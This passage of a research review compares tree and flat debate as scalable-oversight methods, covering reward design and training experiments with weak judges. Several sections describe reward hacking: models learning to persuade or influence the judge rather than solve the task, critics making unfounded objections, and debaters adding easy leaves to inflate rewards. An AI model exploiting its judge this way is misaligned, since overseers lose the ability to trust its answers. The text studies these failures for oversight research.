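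Comparing oversight methods by the judge's accuracy alone can favour the wrong one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge who believes every answer the model gives. If the model is usually right, the judge's accuracy is high even though there is no oversight. In the paper's check on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

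The same thing could happen in a less obvious way when comparing debates. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the two forms perform as follows:

| | Tree debate | Flat debate |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 90% | 70% |
| False claims accepted | 60% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 70% |

Tree debate is more accurate overall, but it accepts twice as many false claims. Experiments should therefore report false acceptances and false rejections separately, so that readers can weigh them for their own purposes. The engineer who approves billing software would probably prefer flat debate, even though it would block 30% of good changes.

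Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly a method rewards honesty, which they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for it. If we treat the acceptance rates in the table as these probabilities, the tree debate scores log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, and the flat debate scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So a model gains more from being honest in the flat debate.

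This measure works for any method in which a model argues for an answer, and it doesn't depend on how often models are honest today. It assumes that a model told to defend a falsehood behaves like a deceptive model. The researchers ran a small test with 100 questions and one weak judge, and did not include tree debate. Debate scored higher than every other method they tried, and consultancy scored lower than a judge working alone.

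The sample also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false acceptances from 30% to 20%, an experimenter needs about 290 false claims for each form of debate, if each form is tested on different claims. With 27 leaves per claim and ten minutes per leaf, human judges would spend about 1,300 hours on the tree debates and, if both forms get equal time, another 1,300 on the flat ones, so early tests will probably use model judges. Their results may not carry over to people, since debate helped human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* but had mixed effects on models.

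Finally, some of the false claims should rest on a misconception that the experimenter has planted in one thread. In the drug debate, she could alter one trial report so that its main figures count deaths or readmissions, and have Alice call them deaths. She would then run three versions:

1. The altered report defines its outcome in a passage that the thread's debaters quote.
2. The definition appears only in a passage that another thread quotes.
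3. The report is unaltered, so an objection to the outcome would be a false alarm.

Tree debate should do relatively well in the first version and flat debate in the second. If tree debate did better in both, that would be strong evidence for splitting a question into sub-claims.

As in any test with planted errors, the experimenter would record the critics' objections, the judge's response and the final verdict separately. She should also choose trials whose result decides the root claim, so that a majority rule can't cancel out the error.

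### Where each form has the advantage

Until someone runs such a test, most of the case for either form rests on theory or worked examples.

| Situation | Form with the advantage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An answer has to cover many separate points | Tree debate | Two experiments, neither of which held computation equal |
| The critic suspects an error but doesn't know where it is | Full-tree debate | Calculations, if the critic can recognise the error in its own thread |
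| The critic can find the error, but the judge has time for only one small claim | Single-path debate | Theory and worked examples |
| The judge can check a whole solution after reading one critique | Flat debate, because it is cheaper | Elasky and colleagues, although they did not test a tree |
| The error appears only when someone compares two parts of the argument | Flat debate | Worked examples; tests of automated reviewers give mixed evidence |
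| An expert's view comes from experience that she can't break into steps | Flat debate | Argument, with no direct test |
| Both debaters and the judge share the same false belief | Neither | Worked examples |

Developers can use both forms. *Tree-of-Concerns* reports a comparison in which its five critics found 22 known limitations, and a single prompt applied to each paper without a debate found 18. Only 10 appeared in both sets, so adding the single prompt would have raised the total from 22 to 30 for a few cents per paper. A cheap critique of the whole answer may therefore be worth running alongside a tree, particularly if its critic has not seen how the debaters split the question.

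## What happens when models are trained on debates

The comparisons of tree and flat debate used models not trained to debate. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training makes the judge's mistakes more serious because debaters learn to repeat whatever has won before.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In debate, a judge gives the score. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model gives eight independent verdicts. If six favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

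Developers use only Alice's first answer after training. In their summary of the work, the researchers therefore accept that Bob may lie, as long as his criticism makes her answers more reliable.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring and stops getting better at the task. Elasky and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's points before using debate verdicts as rewards on a new type of question.

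### Rewarding the leaves or the root

A full-tree debate produces a verdict on every leaf and another on the root, so developers have to decide which verdicts to base the reward on. Suppose a coding model can write two versions of the billing change. The claim that no bill will change has three leaves, covering prices, taxes and discounts, and all three must hold. The intricate version is correct but hard to explain, so the judge accepts each leaf only 60% of the time, independently of the others. The simple version gets discounts wrong, so the judge always rejects that leaf, but it always accepts the other two.

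| Version | Leaves accepted | Average leaf reward | Average root reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intricate and correct | 60% of each | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Simple and wrong | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Simple and wrong, with prices split into ten leaves | 11 of 12 | 0.92 | 0 |

If developers reward the model for winning leaves, it learns to write the faulty version, even though the judge made no mistake. Alice can also raise her reward by adding leaves that are easy to win.

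Rewarding the root avoids this, but only if the combination rule is right. Under a majority rule, the faulty version would earn 1 and the correct one 0.65.

Models also learn slowly from root rewards. The correct version gets no reward in 78% of debates, and each time it fails, Alice gets zero for every thread, including those she argued well. With 27 leaves and a 60% chance of winning each, the judge would accept a correct change about once in a million debates, so training would include almost no successes.

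A possible compromise is to reward a thread only when its verdict changes the root verdict. In the simple version, Alice would earn nothing for prices and taxes, because the root fails whatever the judge decides about them. The reward is harder to calculate when several leaves fail together, because correcting any one of them would leave the root verdict unchanged.

If all the leaves must hold and Bob earns whatever Alice loses at the root, he needs only one rejection, so training will teach him to look for the true leaf that the judge is most likely to reject by mistake.

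None of this arises in a single-path debate, where the verdict on one leaf decides the root. But the model then gets no direct feedback on the branches Bob didn't choose.

### What theory says about rewarding parts

Researchers were considering rewards for parts of a task before anyone proposed debate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as an approach to scalable oversight. In this approach, a top-level agent delegates parts of its task to sub-agents and rewards each for completing its part. The paper warned in a footnote that the sub-agents might do things that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals.

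*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) gives conditions under which rewarding parts of an output is enough. It assumes people can judge only short outputs. Suppose a model writes an essay with ten arguments of 200 words each. A person can assess the ten-point outline or a single 200-word passage, but not the whole essay. A high-level policy chooses the arguments, and low-level policies write them out.

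The reward for each word in a passage is

r + κ × 1(the passage has reached its goal at the last word),

where *r* is a quality score between 0 and 1, and the bonus κ is at least twice the length of the whole essay. Here, quality can earn at most 2,000 points over the essay, while the bonus for one passage is at least 4,000. So a policy can't gain by writing elegantly and leaving out the argument that the next passage builds on.

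With numerical scores, feedback on the passages is enough. The passages' shortfalls add up instead of multiplying, and with a standard learning algorithm, the average shortfall per essay over K essays shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

Rankings show which of two drafts presents an argument better, but not which of two arguments to make, so people may also have to compare outlines. Comparing outlines is easier if people imagine every argument written perfectly, but the model then learns more slowly. To halve the error that comes from the passages, it needs 16 times as many passage comparisons instead of four times as many.

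These results don't carry over directly to the billing change. The essay's score is the sum of its passages' scores, whereas one false leaf makes the billing claim false. Yan and Lipton also assume that the model has good goals that it can always reach, but in a tree debate Alice chooses the sub-claims in order to win.

*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a project outline without results, proposes training the model that splits the task by rewarding it when the recombined answer is correct. This root reward requires some other way of checking the final answer.

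### Guan and Hou's prover and estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on the prover-estimator game, a debate that splits claims into sub-claims. Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each root claim was that a particular option is the correct answer.

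This was a single-path debate, because Alice followed one sub-claim at each level. Stronger models (gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) checked the leaf several times, and the majority result counted as the truth. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and were then trained separately.

For each sub-claim, Bob's reward was

−(y − p)²,

where *p* is his probability and *y* is 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if it is false. If he always said 50%, he would lose 0.25 every time. Alice earned rewards for finding sub-claims that Bob had misjudged and for splits that led to correct answers, and she paid a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob learned in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so she had only about 20 updates.

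Neither Alice nor Bob clearly improved. Bob's error kept fluctuating, and his accuracy stayed at around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and got similar results. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's first sub-claim did not represent the root claim, and the leaf was barely related to that sub-claim. Bob's probabilities stayed close to 50% at every level, even though he had access to the passage.

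Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural. They think the game rewards honesty in theory, but reinforcement learning doesn't lead models to the honest strategy. They say scale doesn't explain the result, yet the likely reasons they give for why the models didn't learn are small models, shallow trees, noisy leaf verdicts and a lack of feedback on the quality of the splits.

The evidence fits the second explanation better. The theorem applies only if the splits are stable, the leaf verdicts are reliable and Bob responds well to Alice. None of these conditions held, so the experiment can't refute it. According to the abstract, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but Alice barely changed, so she can't have learned much. If she had changed a lot and become less honest, that would have been much stronger evidence against the incentives.

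The experiment does expose a practical gap in the theory, which gives no workable way to train a good enough Bob. Guan and Hou suggest closing this gap in stages. Developers would first use leaves that a program can check, then select coherent splits, and then train Bob alone. Once his probabilities were accurate, they would train both models together and test them on hidden flaws. If training still failed, the structural explanation would be much more convincing.

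### Learning an unknown judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a good strategy can exist without being learnable. Debaters in this paper know only a set of possible judges, whereas earlier theory assumed they know how the judge will rule. They learn about the real judge from a single verdict per question and never see the correct answers.

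For some sets of judges, learning is impossible if the debaters compete, but debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating Bob still raises counterarguments, but he does so to find out what the judge's verdicts imply about the right answer. These specially constructed cases show that the mismatch Guan and Hou describe is possible, but they don't show how often competition hinders learning in practice.

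A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes when every verdict is right, but any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k* when *k* verdicts are wrong. With *d* = 20 and ten wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the error rate eventually falls to about the share of wrong labels, but here it may never get that low. This result is a concern for tree debate because a judge has many chances to be wrong in a tree with many leaves, although they did not analyse trees.

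### Choosing the best of many answers

Earlier work trained debaters through self-play. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. But the experimenters assigned the debaters' sides, so the study could not show whether training leads a model to choose better answers.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this question without any training. Its researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training, because both favour whatever the judge likes. If there are *N* answers and the researchers draw *n* of them with replacement, the chance of keeping the answer ranked *r*-th from the bottom is

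(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 answers and ten draws, they keep the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% if they picked at random.

The main experiments used 28 difficult questions, including programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge.

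On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and the rebuttal also helped. On the Lean proofs, the critic reduced exploitation of the judge, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy. Giving the model more thinking time instead of using debate worked less well on the programs and puzzles but better on the proofs.

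Longer debates were more robust in some settings but not in all. The debates were also flat, since each was about the whole solution. The branches of the study's tree are alternative solutions and replies rather than sub-claims. "Deeper" here means more rounds, so the result doesn't show that more levels of sub-claims would help. The researchers name splitting problems into simpler sub-claims as a next step.

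Selecting the strongest critiques as well as the best solutions did not clearly improve accuracy, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit. If selecting critiques also made little difference in trees, developers could use an untrained critic in each thread and save a lot of computation. But stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the critic worked out a specific input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them lowered accuracy. Splitting a program into smaller claims might make counterexamples easier to find, which would make a better critic more useful in a tree.

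### Better answers despite a worse judge

In July 2026, another team published an early update on training debaters with reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The team tried two versions of flat debate, one in which the critic spoke once and one in which the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

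The proposer became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between that of a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent and that of a model trained on the correct answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the methods gave similar results.

In the longer debates, the weak judge became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

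Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between good and bad answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. She now rejects most correct solutions, but she is still 20 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

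A tree would weaken this signal. Suppose the same judge accepts 30% of true leaves and 10% of false ones, and accepts a root only if she accepts all three of its leaves. She accepts the root 2.7% of the time if every leaf is true and 0.9% of the time if one is false. The advantage of a true claim shrinks from 20 percentage points to 1.8, so the model would need many more debates to learn from it. Flat debate can apparently still provide a useful training signal when the critic misleads the judge fairly often, but a tree with this rule might not.

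The results are preliminary. The published curves came from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also notes that the model could already solve most of the problems, and suggests that this led the team to limit how long it could reason.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

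The Google DeepMind researchers chose harder problems, similar to those in a selective American school competition. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
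|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. The gain was a modest two percentage points, and the researchers say their statistics overstate its certainty because several attempts at the same problem are not independent.

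After accuracy peaked, the model trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to influence the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the peak itself because developers can't tell when to stop training if they have no correct answers to compare with.

This was again a flat debate, with one critique of a whole solution. The researchers also tested adding a rebuttal, which made no difference with the normal judge but helped when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length before answering. With the rebuttal, training with this weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. An extra round can therefore make up for some weakness in a judge. Smaller claims might do the same, but the researchers did not test this here.

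In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate and made accuracy collapse, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that such a limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. A tree might ease this problem, because with 100 words in each of 27 threads, Bob could write 2,700 words while the judge would read only 100 at a time. But each thread would also give Bob another chance to mislead her.

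In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn during training worked no better than no critic, and the researchers conclude that the two roles have to train together. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an unimproved critic was enough. The difference may be because choosing the best of ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does.

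In the team's closest test of splitting an answer into parts, which had no critic, Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without this format. The researchers suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the final answer, so the model could be rewarded for a correct answer with a faulty step, which a debate over each step would have penalised. The result is therefore weak evidence about tree debate, but it suggests that dividing an answer into small pieces won't protect a judge if nobody challenges the pieces.
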